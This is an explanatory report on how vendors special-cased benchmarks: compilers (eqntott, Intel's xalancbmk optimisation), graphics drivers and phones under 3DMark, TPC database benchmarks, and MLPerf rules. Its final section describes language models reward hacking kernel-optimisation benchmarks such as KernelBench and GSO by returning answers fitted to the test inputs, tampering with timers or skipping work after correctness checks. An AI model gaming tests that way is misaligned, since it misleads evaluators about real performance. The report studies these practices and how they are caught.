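SPEC's legal authority over testers comes from the benchmark's licence, which requires every result made public to follow the rules or be clearly labelled as an estimate. The fair use rules allow labelled estimates to be produced by any method, from detailed simulation to "by whiteboard or dartboard". A company may even publish an estimated peak score without a base score.

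For a compliant result, the tester must disclose the hardware, the software, the configuration file and all the tuning. A file must describe each flag in enough detail for a technical reader to form a first opinion on whether to use it, and must mention any risk to safety or accuracy. Disclosure works well for settings but less well for benchmark specials, because an accurate description of -O3 as a standard set of optimisations would not reveal a benchmark recogniser hidden inside it.

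The requirement that customers can obtain the product makes results easier for outsiders to check. A tester may use a pre-release compiler, but the finished version must be generally available within three months of the result's first publication, with the same performance features. Other people should then be able to reproduce the score, apart from small variations between runs. A rival who suspects that the compiler recognises a SPEC program can also get the compiler, rename a function in the program and see whether the speed-up disappears.

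SPEC encourages testers to submit results for review before publication but does not require it. Under the policies of its Open Systems Group (SPEC, 2024), which is responsible for the processor benchmarks, committee members typically have two weeks to examine a batch of results. At least one member must read each result closely, and that reviewer should not work for a company whose technology contributed to the score. Competitors therefore do much of the checking, and they have the knowledge and motive to do it well. They also see each other's new ideas, so SPEC asks members not to use a new optimisation from somebody else's submission until its review is over.

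A company can avoid this review by announcing a score in a press release or on its own website. Any SPEC member may then ask for the raw file, which is the record of the run that SPEC's tools produce, and the company must supply it within ten working days. If the company announced only a peak score, it must also supply the base score on request. The information becomes public at once. In SPEC's example, Company A announces an impressive peak score, and Company B learns from the file that the run used 50 chips. Company B may advertise that its own machine scores almost as much with 25 chips. Customers and journalists have no right to request the file unless they belong to a SPEC member organisation.

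If the committee thinks a submitted result breaks the rules, it votes on whether to reject it. The submitter can withdraw or correct the result, or appeal to the group's steering committee and then to SPEC's board. SPEC may also require a new test, require the tester to make an optimisation more general, or change or remove a benchmark program.

Rule 5.7, on non-compliant results, sets no penalties itself and refers readers to the group's policies and to a separate document on violations, penalties and remedies. Under the policies, the committee can reopen a published result. If it finds a violation, SPEC replaces the overall score and the scores for individual programs with "NC", for non-compliant, and adds the reasons at the top of the page. The submitter may add an explanation of how it has dealt with the problem, if the committee approves the text. SPEC keeps the page up, so readers can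 still see who submitted the result and which rule it broke.

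## Did SPEC's rules stop compilers being written for its benchmarks?

SPEC's rules did not stop vendors from writing compiler optimisations for its benchmarks. In the clearest case, SPEC ruled in 2024 that Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one program, and added a note to more than 2,600 published results. The optimisation had raised base scores as well as peak scores. The rules did help people notice and correct such cases, but some of the Intel scores had been public for more than a year when SPEC ruled.

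### Eqntott

Eqntott, one of the six integer programs in SPEC92, turns logical equations into truth tables. It spent 79 to 85% of its running time in one small function, as Weicker (1995) explained in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*. The function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers, treating any 2 as a 0, and stops at the first position where they differ.

Most processors of the time worked best with 32-bit numbers, so a compiler could make the program load two neighbouring numbers from each list as one 32-bit number. If the two 32-bit numbers are equal, both positions match and the program can move on. If not, it has to check each position separately, because a 2 in one list and a 0 in the other still count as a match. Where the lists agree, this halves the number of loads and comparisons.

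According to Mashey, optimising these few lines raised the whole SPECint92 score by 20%. The score is a geometric mean over six programs, so eqntott must have run about three times as fast (1.2 to the sixth power is 2.99). Intel (1996) reported a gain of 15 to 18% for its own processors, which implies a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times.

On 5 January 1996, Intel apologised for a bug in a beta version of its compiler that had overstated SPECint92 results by about 10%. The error affected results for the Pentium Pro and the faster Pentiums, in some cases since September 1995. Intel promised corrected results within ten days. According to Intel, a correct version of the optimisation would still have raised the score by roughly 5 to 7%.

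SPEC's checks on the program's output had not caught the bug. Cliff Click, a compiler researcher at Motorola, explained that a faulty version of the loop could stop too early and still produce the right answer on SPEC's input. Another program, or eqntott with different input, might have given a wrong answer. Mashey thought engineers at Motorola or IBM had found the bug, though he wasn't certain.

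### Was the eqntott optimisation general?

Andy Glew, who believed he was the first at Intel to code the optimisation, had defended it two months before Intel announced the bug. In *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers*, Glew (1995) called it a special case "that occurs in a lot of code" and said it would help any program that works through lists of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. He thought some of the compiler's earlier changes to eqntott were "a lot dirtier", because they rearranged its IF statements in ways that nothing in the code itself justified.

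Glew also pointed out that Digital had used the optimisation first. Digital's Alpha processor was bad at handling 16-bit numbers, so it had more to gain. Intel said in its performance brief that it had included some of the eqntott optimisations so that it could compete on equal terms with vendors already using them. According to Mashey, some vendors refused to use certain hacks they knew about. In a suite that included eqntott, a vendor who refused would have given up as much as a fifth of its score.

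Click told Mashey that the technique was respectable. In image processing, for example, each pixel may be a single byte, as Click (1995) had noted elsewhere, and handling several bytes at once is the right approach. Mashey replied that he had nothing against a general version that also sped up plenty of other code, but everything he had seen suggested "very precise recognizers". Click largely agreed, saying that the general version was hard to write, so compilers usually looked for code very close to eqntott's and optimised only that.

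So the two men agreed that the technique was general but that most implementations were not. Glew said that Intel's was general, or would become so as its compilers improved. An outsider could test such a claim by changing eqntott slightly and checking, as Weicker proposed, whether the compiler still produced correct code and optimised the program in a similar way. Weicker warned that an unusually high score, or machine code that looked hand-written, did not prove anything improper.

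Christopher Glaeser of the compiler-testing company Nullstone published programs of this kind. In *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited*, Glaeser (1996) added one with a wider range of input values than eqntott's, to catch compilers that assumed the original range. Another moved the lists to different memory addresses, to catch compilers that relied on a convenient alignment.

SPEC already had a rule against software designed specifically for its benchmarks, but its members disagreed about whether SPEC should judge individual optimisations at all. They did agree that a benchmark should not tempt vendors to write such software. SPEC left eqntott out of SPEC95 and reserved the right to drop any compromised program from a suite. Weicker wrote that SPEC might have dropped eqntott from SPEC92 too if SPEC95 had not been coming so soon.

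### 179.art and libquantum

Similar arguments continued with CPU2000. Sun's compiler reportedly made 179.art, one of the 14 floating-point programs, about seven times as fast on some early 900 MHz machines, which would have raised the suite's score by 15%. Another optimisation reportedly made 171.swim 4.6 times as fast on a different Sun system. Together they would have raised the score by about 28%. Critics accepted that the swim optimisation was valid, but doubted it would work on slightly different source code.

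Libquantum, a CPU2006 program that simulates a quantum computer, also has a reputation as an easy target for compiler writers. SPEC did not keep it for CPU2017. SPEC seems to have made no public ruling against an optimisation of either art or libquantum, so the two programs are weak evidence about how well it enforced its rules.

### The ruling on Intel's compiler

There is much better evidence about xalancbmk, one of the ten programs in each of CPU2017's two integer suites. It converts XML documents into HTML and other formats. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported in February 2024 that SPEC had added a note to well over 2,000 results. Tom's Hardware later put the number at more than 2,600.

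SPEC said in the note that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to improve xalancbmk specifically, and that the resulting transformation had "narrow applicability". SPEC would publish no more results that used it, but left the existing ones in its database "for historical reference".

The word "dataset" makes the ruling more serious, because a compiler with built-in knowledge of the data would get around SPEC's limits on feedback-directed optimisation.

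SPEC did not describe the transformation, so outsiders cannot easily judge how narrow it was. A ServeTheHome reader suggested that other programs that translate documents might contain similar code. The reports from ServeTheHome, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot include no response from Intel. Erika Morphy of TechSpot attributed the discovery to an internal SPEC audit in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*.

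Tom's Hardware, citing the technology site Phoronix, reported that the optimisation was in versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome looked at about 100 results and consistently found notes on those from version 2022.1 and none on those from 2023.2.3. Most of the affected machines had Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. ServeTheHome saw no AMD machines among them, presumably because makers of AMD machines seldom use Intel's compiler. For a buyer comparing the two companies' processors, the error would therefore always have favoured Intel.

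One of the annotated results had stood for almost 13 months, since January 2023, when SPEC added the notes. Others may have stood for much longer, because the 2022.1 compiler had been available since May 2022. Dell was testing with version 2023.2.3 on 4 December 2023, so customers could get a compiler without the optimisation before SPEC told them about the problem. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC and Intel had settled the matter privately some time earlier.

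### How much the optimisation raised scores

ServeTheHome compared two results in *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. One was for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) server, which SPEC (2023) lists with the note. The other was for a Dell server with a newer and slightly faster processor, which SPEC (2023) lists without it. Both machines had 120 processor cores of nearly the same design and ran 240 copies of each program. These are their base results, where a higher number is better:

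| Program | HPE, compiler 2022.1 | Dell, compiler 2023.2.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 755 | 805 | +7% |
| gcc | 697 | 824 | +18% |
| mcf | 1,410 | 1,520 | +8% |
| omnetpp | 528 | 618 | +17% |
| **xalancbmk** | **1,700** | **1,410** | **−17%** |
| x264 | 2,020 | 2,130 | +5% |
| deepsjeng | 747 | 769 | +3% |
| leela | 707 | 727 | +3% |
| exchange2 | 1,700 | 2,160 | +27% |
| xz | 484 | 524 | +8% |
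| Overall | 948 | 1,020 | +8% |

The newer machine scored higher than the HPE machine on nine programs, by about 10% on average, but clearly lower on xalancbmk. If xalancbmk had followed the same pattern, the HPE machine would have scored about 1,280 on it without the optimisation, instead of 1,700. That suggests the optimisation made the program about a third faster and raised the overall score by about 3%.

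This estimate is rough because the Dell server also had faster memory and a much larger cache, and the newer compiler may have improved other things. A comparison with another HPE server of the same model, listed in SPEC (2024), avoids some of these problems. That server has a smaller processor from the same generation and a later compiler. Per core, the annotated machine did between 22% worse and 10% better than this one on nine of the programs, but 27% better on xalancbmk. Relative to the average of those nine, the gain on xalancbmk is again about 30%.

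Phoronix's estimates, as reported by Morphy, were somewhat higher, at about 4% on the SPECrate score and 9% on the SPECspeed score. With ten programs in a suite, xalancbmk would have to run about 1.5 times as fast to raise the score by 4%, and about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by 9%.

The published speed results also point to a large effect. SPEC (2023) gives a ratio of 27.0 on xalancbmk for a Dell server with software from May 2022. SPEC (2026) gives 14.5 for a machine with a newer Xeon processor and the 2026.0 compiler. The machines differ in many ways, but hardware alone probably doesn't explain why the newer one is only about half as fast.

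### Why base scores rose too

Testers followed the rules for base and still published inflated base scores. SPEC (2023) lists a base-only result for an xFusion server, with the same note as the others. xFusion compiled all four C++ programs in the suite with the same optimisation flags, including the ordinary -O3, and none of the flags refers to xalancbmk.

The HPE server's base and peak results for xalancbmk are identical, including the individual running times of 149, 149 and 150 seconds. HPE probably reused the base build for peak, as the configuration in the later HPE result explicitly does for xalancbmk. The base settings were evidently good enough that HPE saw no reason to tune the program further.

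The annotated HPE server scored 948 overall for base and 982 for peak (SPEC 2023, PDF version). The 3.6% difference came entirely from perlbench, gcc and x264, which HPE had tuned separately. A reader who treated a large gap between base and peak as a warning sign would have suspected those three programs and trusted xalancbmk, where the gap was zero.

The same compiler builds the base and peak versions, and ordinary settings could switch on the optimisation that Intel had put inside it. As intended, the base rules did exclude flags chosen for individual programs, such as the separate gcc settings that added 27% to that program's peak result on the HPE machine. But they could not remove the effect of Intel's knowledge of xalancbmk.

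This also oddly put the blame on the server makers rather than on Intel. SPEC's notes appear on the result pages of HPE, Dell and xFusion, which had submitted the results. SPEC refers there to "the compiler used for this result" and does not name Intel. A server maker that uses a standard commercial compiler probably has no practical way to find an optimisation written for a benchmark and hidden inside it.

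### What the rules did achieve

SPEC requires every result to list the exact version of the compiler. Once somebody had found the problem, SPEC could therefore apply one ruling to thousands of results from different companies without repeating any tests.

Readers can also correct the scores, because SPEC publishes the figures for every program. Leaving out xalancbmk gives an overall base score of about 888 for the HPE server and 981 for the Dell, so Dell's lead grows from 8% to 10%. Mashey said SPEC had always insisted on publishing all the numbers so that people could judge which programs resembled their own work. Rivals can also use those numbers to spot an outlier like xalancbmk.

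SPEC's public correction was weaker than it might have been, because it left the original scores in place and added an explanation instead of replacing them with "NC". This preserves the historical record, but anyone who copies the scores without the notes will copy inflated numbers. Tom's Hardware described the results as invalidated, which is a fair summary of SPEC's judgement, although the pages still show the scores.

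It is hard to tell how much special-casing the rules deterred. Vendors may have abandoned many optimisations because they expected rivals to object, and nobody would have a record of those. Some special-casing may also have gone undetected. Eqntott and xalancbmk stood out because a single program became much faster. If small targeted optimisations made each of the ten programs 5% faster, the overall score would rise by 5%, more than the estimated effect of the xalancbmk optimisation on SPECrate, but no single result would look unusual.

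## How did graphics, phone, database and machine-learning benchmarks deal with special-casing?

Other benchmark owners had the same problem as SPEC and handled it in different ways. Futuremark, the company behind the graphics benchmark 3DMark, changed its program so that graphics drivers no longer recognised it, and later removed phones from its rankings for giving its app special treatment. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which defines database benchmarks, split one benchmark into two, only one of which let testers prepare for the queries. MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run machine-learning models, reports results where everyone used the same model separately from the rest.

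### 3DMark03 and Nvidia's drivers

A driver is the software that translates a program's instructions for a graphics card. Like a compiler, it lets a vendor raise benchmark scores without changing the hardware. The 3DMark03 benchmark had a card draw four scenes resembling computer games and scored it on how quickly it drew them. In each scene, the camera followed the same path on every run.

Companies that paid to join Futuremark's development programme got a version of 3DMark03 with a camera they could move freely. When they moved it on Nvidia's cards, parts of the scenes looked wrong. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), published on 23 May, identified eight ways Nvidia's drivers recognised parts of the benchmark.

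In one scene, the driver cut off the sky just beyond the edge of the normal view, so the card had less to draw. In others, it ignored instructions to clear the previous picture from memory before drawing the next one. With the free camera, testers could see the sky end abruptly and the stars smear. The driver also appeared to replace the benchmark's water shader, a small program that calculates how the water should look, with a faster one of Nvidia's own. The water looked similar but not identical, and the frame rate early in that scene more than doubled on some systems.

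Futuremark found that trivial changes to 3DMark03 stopped the recognition. For most shaders, swapping two registers (the slots where a shader keeps its numbers) was enough, and this did not change the calculation or the picture. With these changes, the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark called this a drop of 24.1%, but that is how much recognition had raised the score, and the drop was 19.4%.

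ATI, a rival maker of graphics chips, lost 1.9% on its Radeon 9800 Pro, almost entirely because of one scene. ATI admitted reordering the instructions in that scene to suit its chip, according to *Nvidia cries foul as hand caught in cookie jar*. The scene still looked exactly as Futuremark had intended, but ATI promised to remove the change from its next driver. The change would pass Weicker's test of correctness but fail Mashey's test of usefulness elsewhere, because it applied to only one scene in one benchmark.

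### How the dispute with Nvidia ended

On 2 June, ten days after the audit, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint statement, which TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003) reproduces. Futuremark now described Nvidia's driver design as "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". The Register (2003) concluded that Futuremark seemed to have been completely wrong.

In its statement, Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" but none of its eight findings, and it still prohibited changes to the benchmark's workload. It also kept the patch that blocked the optimisations. Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims* reports that scores for Nvidia's latest hardware fell by 14 to 22% in ZDNet's own tests with the patched version.

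Nvidia said that it worked with game developers to optimise their games, including the shaders, and would have preferred to do the same with 3DMark03. This is a reasonable defence of a faster water shader, since players of games with similar shaders would benefit. But it doesn't justify the missing sky, because a player who can look around would soon notice the edge.

Weinand reported in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23* that Nvidia soon got around the patch with a later driver, which reactivated the optimisations. The FX 5900 Ultra's score rose about 21%, from 4,729 with the old driver to 5,715 with the new one. In the water scene, the frame rate rose from 19.1 to 33.9 frames per second.

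In September, Futuremark (2003) published guidelines that banned optimisations specific to 3DMark. The guidelines also banned detecting the program, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark approved the detection to work around a hardware error. Drivers could still use general optimisations if the picture was mathematically consistent with the one from Microsoft's reference software. In November, Futuremark (2003) released another patch and a list of approved drivers, and said it would use only scores from those drivers in its official comparisons.

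De Maesschalck (2003), in *NVIDIA accuses Futuremark for disabling certain functions in their drivers*, reported Nvidia's objection that the new patch had disabled a compiler in its driver that improved shaders in all applications. A general compiler should have kept working after small changes to a shader. Independent testers could have checked Nvidia's claim by making similar changes to shaders from other programs and seeing whether they slowed down too.

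UL Solutions, which now owns 3DMark, has kept most of these restrictions. Its *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* also forbid devices from removing or replacing any of the requested work, even if the output would be the same. This is stricter than SPEC's approach, since compilers routinely delete calculations whose results are never used. SPEC wants to measure the compiler along with the processor, whereas 3DMark is meant to give every graphics card the same amount of work.

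### Phones that recognised a benchmark by name

A phone normally slows its processor when it has little to do or gets too hot. In July 2013, the technology site AnandTech found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 made exceptions for certain benchmarks. When running them, the phone switched its processor to full speed immediately, and one version also raised its heat limits so that the graphics chip could run faster.

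Many mobile devices switched to full speed for benchmarks. *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) listed 13 devices and seven benchmarks. Eight of the devices did this for at least one benchmark, and Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 did it for six. Among the manufacturers that AnandTech worked with, only Apple and Motorola had not shipped a device that did this.

These phones did all the work in the benchmark, unlike Nvidia's drivers, but at a speed that people would not get in their other apps, at least not without using more power and producing more heat.

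Testers exposed this special-casing by running renamed copies of the benchmarks. On the Note 3, the graphics benchmark Basemark X ran 3.3% faster under its own name when it drew to the screen, and 10% faster when it drew only to memory. Shimpi and Klug estimated gains of up to 5% on their processor tests and somewhat under 10% on their graphics tests. Some Samsung phones gained as much as 20% on Geekbench 3, according to Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014).

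Geekbench's developers added a boost detector to the app, which attached a report to every result that users uploaded. After analysing thousands of reports, they found boosting on ten models from Samsung and Sony, all running Android 4.3. They excluded those models' Android 4.3 results from their Android chart. Futuremark "delisted" phones that broke its rules, removing them from the 3DMark rankings.

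### Did delisting change what phone makers did?

Samsung removed the boost from its phones in Android 4.4, and Futuremark put the Galaxy S4 and Note 3 back in its rankings. In *Benchmark Cheaters Galaxy S4, Note 3 Absolved in 4.4 Update*, Yam quotes Futuremark's director of engineering, Jani Joki, as saying that "our actions have paid off". Delisting probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Samsung had also had months of bad publicity.

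Other manufacturers continued to special-case benchmarks. In September 2018, UL (2018) delisted four Huawei phones. It had tested three of them with a private version of 3DMark, and scores from the public app were up to 47% higher. UL found a gap of up to 41% on Oppo phones, and Oppo admitted to UL that its phones detected the public app.

The largest case involved the chip company MediaTek. AnandTech tested one Oppo phone with a MediaTek chip on PCMark, another of UL's benchmarks, and found a 30% difference in the overall score between the public and private versions. It also found lists of benchmark names in the software of many other phones with MediaTek chips. In response, UL (2020) delisted over 50 models from more than 25 companies. UL applied one finding to everyone who had used the same supplier, as SPEC did with its notes on results from Intel's compiler. MediaTek said it followed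 accepted industry standards, but UL disputed this.

In April 2026, UL delisted two Nubia REDMAGIC phones. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports that the phones scored up to 24% higher on the public 3DMark app than on a renamed copy, and that parts of their surface exceeded 50°C. Nubia replied that its phones have a fan and liquid cooling, and that users can get the same performance in other apps by turning on "Diablo Mode", according to Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026).

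UL allows optional performance modes as long as they are off by default and the user turns them on. Nubia's REDMAGIC phones broke this rule by switching to higher performance when they detected 3DMark, and UL could find no way to prevent it. Nubia could have obtained the same score within the rules by leaving the choice to the user. Huawei promised roughly this in 2018, when it agreed to give users access to its hidden performance mode.

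Delisting therefore removes a manufacturer's ranking once somebody catches the special-casing, but it has not stopped the practice. Enforcement has also depended heavily on outsiders. AnandTech's reports led to the Huawei and MediaTek delistings, and a YouTuber drew attention to the REDMAGIC scores.

Testing a phone with a renamed copy of a benchmark catches only phones that recognise the benchmark by name. Shimpi and Klug expected manufacturers to start recognising a benchmark's code or behaviour instead. A phone that did this would also speed up the renamed copy, and the two scores would match. UL's published cases all involve phones that recognised the name, but its test can catch only those phones.

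### Databases that knew the questions

The TPC approved the TPC-D benchmark in April 1995. It consisted of a business database and 17 complicated queries about the data. It was meant to represent ad hoc use, in which people ask new questions that the database has not been set up to answer.

By early 1999, the running times of several queries had fallen almost to zero. Shanley (1999), in *TPC Benchmark Status*, explained that database companies had started to calculate parts of the answers in advance. Suppose a query asks for a company's total sales in each country, and the database contains ten million sales. Normally the database would have to read and add up all of them. If it stores a total for each country when it loads the data, it can answer the query by reading a few dozen numbers. The new products could use these stored totals automatically, without any change to the wording of the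 query.

The TPC's members agreed that this technique was valuable to customers and that TPC-D had helped to bring it about. Many companies run the same reports every week and want them to finish sooner. But a database can store useful totals only if somebody knows roughly what people will ask, and TPC-D was supposed to measure how well databases answer questions that nobody has predicted. Like cache blocking on matrix300, the technique was useful in general but made the benchmark misleading.

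Companies also used the technique in their marketing. ITPro Today's *All's Fair?* describes how Microsoft answered a public challenge from Oracle by running a TPC-D query with OLAP Services, its product for analysing summarised data. Microsoft's test did not follow the benchmark's rules either.

The TPC let the more than 100 existing results stand. Shanley argued that the comparison was fair because every company could have used the new technique under the same rules. That may have been fair to the companies, but a buyer comparing an older result with a newer one could easily have credited the machine with a speedup that came from precomputed answers.

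### TPC-H and TPC-R

In April 1999, the TPC replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks after a vote that required a two-thirds majority. TPC-H represents ad hoc questions, so testers may not use structures that compute answers while the data is loading. TPC-R allowed these structures because it represented regular business reports. Both used the same database and calculated the score in the same way, but Shanley warned against comparing TPC-H scores with TPC-R scores.

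The TPC also changed how it reported results. TPC-D had separate main scores for a single user and for several users at once. Shanley thought each score showed something real, but that having two had caused "more confusion than illumination in the marketplace". TPC-H and TPC-R each combined the two measures into one score.

TPC-H survived, but *The Making of TPC-DS*, by Nambiar and Poess, reports that TPC-R never attracted much attention and that the TPC withdrew it in January 2006. The paper does not explain the lack of interest. One possible reason is that when everyone may prepare the answers, the remaining running times are a poor measure of how well a database handles difficult work.

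TPC-H had its own weakness, because its queries are public and testers must only behave as if they didn't know them in advance. Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, pointed out that engineers could tune a database's optimiser, the part that decides how to carry out a query, for the few queries in the benchmark. The rules forbid stored answers, which an inspector can look for, but they cannot prevent engineers from knowing the queries.

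The TPC tried to improve on this with its next benchmark, TPC-DS, which Nambiar and Poess described in 2006. It has 99 queries, with some values filled in at random. It also combines regular reports and ad hoc queries in a single test by dividing an imaginary retailer's data between them. Testers may prepare elaborate summaries for the reporting part but may use only basic aids for the ad hoc part. More queries and random values make narrow tuning less rewarding, although engineers can still study the general form of each query.

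### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf belongs to MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and non-profit organisations. MLPerf's inference benchmarks measure how quickly a system can run a trained model, for example to label images, and its training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model.

In MLPerf's closed division, everyone has to run the same model, so that the results show differences between systems. In the open division, submitters may use a different model, such as a smaller one that labels images almost as accurately. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results from the two divisions to state how they differ.

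The closed division still leaves room for tuning. Submitters write their own code for each benchmark, and they may convert a model's numbers to a less precise format that the hardware can process faster. For some models, the results must reach either 99% or 99.9% of a target accuracy, depending on the category. Because submitters can tune for each benchmark separately, a closed result is in that way more like a SPEC peak result than a base result, which must use common settings across programs.

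MLPerf's *Inference Rules* separately ban special-casing. Systems "should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks", and an implementation must not contain any information about the content of the input data. Without the second rule, a company could store the correct labels for the test images and return them instead of running the model.

MLPerf also gives submitters little time to tune a system to one particular sequence of requests. The software that sends the requests uses random numbers, and submitters learn the seed, the starting value that determines those numbers, only a week before the deadline.

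### How competitors review MLPerf results

SPEC lets a company announce a result that no committee has seen, whereas MLPerf reviews submissions for about three weeks before publication. In the example schedule in MLPerf's submission rules, submitters have a week to examine one another's entries and file objections. In the second week, the submitters of the challenged entries respond and the committee starts to rule on the objections. In the third week, those submitters correct or withdraw their entries.

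Every submitter has a representative on the committee. If discussion fails, each submitting organisation has one vote, even on its own results. The rules justify this as a "balance of interests" because competitors are on the committee too. Two-thirds of the submitters can vote to exclude an entry, for example because they consider it deceptive. The committee may waive a correction if the problem changes performance by less than 2% in total and does not affect the ranking.

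An auditor can also ask a submitter to reproduce its results on any of the benchmarks, including ones picked at random. Since the submitter does not know which the auditor will choose, it has reason to make sure that all its results are reproducible. But a rerun on the same system would also reproduce any gain from a hidden recogniser, so the reviewers need to look at the code as well.

Submitters must provide their code under an open-source licence, which makes it much easier to inspect than a driver or a commercial compiler. But third-party libraries do not need such a licence. If a chip maker put a recogniser in a closed library, a server maker could submit results without knowing about it, as happened with Intel's compiler.

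MLPerf also lets submitters to its training benchmarks adopt hyperparameters from other entries during the review, if they declare it. Hyperparameters are training settings, such as how much to adjust the model after each batch of examples. The rule reduces the reward for a long search, because a company that has spent weeks finding good settings may have to share the benefit with its rivals.

It is hard to judge how well this works because the committee keeps its deliberations and votes confidential. Its decisions also do not set precedents. If reviewers catch a recogniser and the submitter removes it, the public may never hear about it. By contrast, SPEC published its notes on the xalancbmk results late, but anyone can read them.

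### Settings, prior knowledge and method

The benchmark owners separate legitimate results in different ways, but they also forbid some things in either category:

| Benchmark | What separates the results | What is forbidden in either case |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU | Settings: the same for all programs in a language, or chosen for each program | Benchmark specials |
| 3DMark on phones | Settings: the normal mode, or a faster one that the user turns on | Recognising the app and treating it differently |
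| TPC-H and TPC-R | Prior knowledge: whether the tester may prepare for the queries | Dividing up tables using knowledge of the data in them |
| MLPerf | Method: whether everyone must run the same model | Detecting the benchmark or storing information about its inputs |

Rules about settings are the easiest to check, because a tester can list the settings and somebody else can try them. Restrictions on method take more work to check, since a reviewer has to read the code or compare its output with a reference. But neither check shows what the engineers knew when they wrote the software. Two companies could submit the same model to MLPerf's closed division with equally ordinary settings, even if one had tailored its code to the test inputs.

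Prior knowledge of the benchmark matters most for a buyer whose programs or questions differ from the benchmark's, and is also the hardest to restrict. The TPC could ban stored answers because they take up space in the database, where an inspector can find them. It had no comparable way to identify an optimiser that somebody had adjusted after studying the queries.

Changing a benchmark slightly can sometimes reveal that a product recognises it. Futuremark swapped registers in its shaders, and phone testers renamed an app. Neither change altered the amount of work, so a large fall in performance was strong evidence that the product had recognised the benchmark. But the change has to affect whatever the product uses to recognise the benchmark. Renaming 3DMark, for example, would not have exposed a driver that recognised its water shader.

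## How do programs written by language models exploit public optimisation benchmarks?

Language models have written programs that earn high scores for speed without doing the work any faster. Some return a trivial answer that happens to be right for the test inputs. Others interfere with the timer, or skip the work once the test harness has checked their answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the task's author did not intend.

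Engineers built the special treatment of benchmarks into compilers, graphics drivers and phones before anyone ran the test. A language model writes a new program for every task, so it can also come up with special treatment during the test, using whatever information is available about the benchmark's inputs and timer.

### How three benchmarks keep score

A kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models write kernels, using 250 tasks. Each task is working code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster replacement that gives the same answers. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, a hundred a short sequence of operations, and fifty a complete neural network.

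The harness compares the two versions' answers on five random inputs and then times both. The model sees the code that generates the inputs, including their size and range. Showing this code is reasonable because the best kernel depends on the size and number format of the data. The benchmark includes no expert kernels that a model could copy.

KernelBench's main measure is called fast_p:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch) ÷ (number of tasks)

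Suppose a model writes kernels for five tasks. Four give the right answers and run 3, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The fifth runs ten times as fast but gives a wrong answer. Two correct kernels are faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 40%. Only one is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%, and fast_0, which counts every correct kernel, is 80%. The fifth kernel counts towards none of these scores unless the tests miss its mistake.

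*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from the histories of 10 open-source codebases, each based on a change that made the code much faster. The model gets the code from before the developer's change, along with one performance test, and has to make the code faster. It passes if the patched code still gives correct answers and runs at least 95% as fast as the developer's version. If the developer's version takes 2 seconds on a test, the model's version may take about 2.1.

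Most tasks have several tests, and GSO combines their speed-ups using the harmonic mean (the number of tests divided by the sum of the inverse speed-ups). The geometric mean that SPEC uses would be easier to exploit for GSO. If a patch makes one of two tests 1,000 times as fast and the other a tenth as fast, the geometric mean of the speed-ups is 10, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took a different approach. "SOL" stands for speed of light, their term for the fastest time the hardware could possibly achieve. Their 235 tasks come from 124 AI models and run on Nvidia's B200 processor. If *L* is the limit, *B* the time of a baseline program and *K* the time of the model's kernel, the score is:

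(*B* − *L*) ÷ ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100 microseconds, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The benchmark score is the average of the kernel scores, and incorrect kernels score zero.

| | KernelBench | GSO | SOL-ExecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 250 | 102 | 235 |
| What a model has to beat or match | PyTorch | An expert's patch | A baseline program, then the hardware limit |
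| Public | PyTorch code, input generators, harness | Code, tests, expert patches | Specifications, PyTorch code, harness |
| Not public | No expert kernels exist | – | The baseline program |

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2025, Ouyang and colleagues tested models that, on average, beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of KernelBench tasks. On GSO, no model in the original 2025 paper passed 5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 became the first to reach 25% that winter, according to GSO (2025). An undated table in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, with no indication of whether these scores exclude hacks. Both models were available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better or take different shortcuts.

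### A stricter version of KernelBench

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on KernelBench in May 2026, using Nvidia H200 processors. Each model made five separate attempts at every task, without feedback, and was scored on its fastest kernel that passed the tests.

Taking the best of five attempts makes shortcuts more likely to appear in the results. If a model takes a shortcut that fools the tests in 5% of its attempts at a task, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five attempts will do so. That attempt will often be the fastest and so become the model's result.

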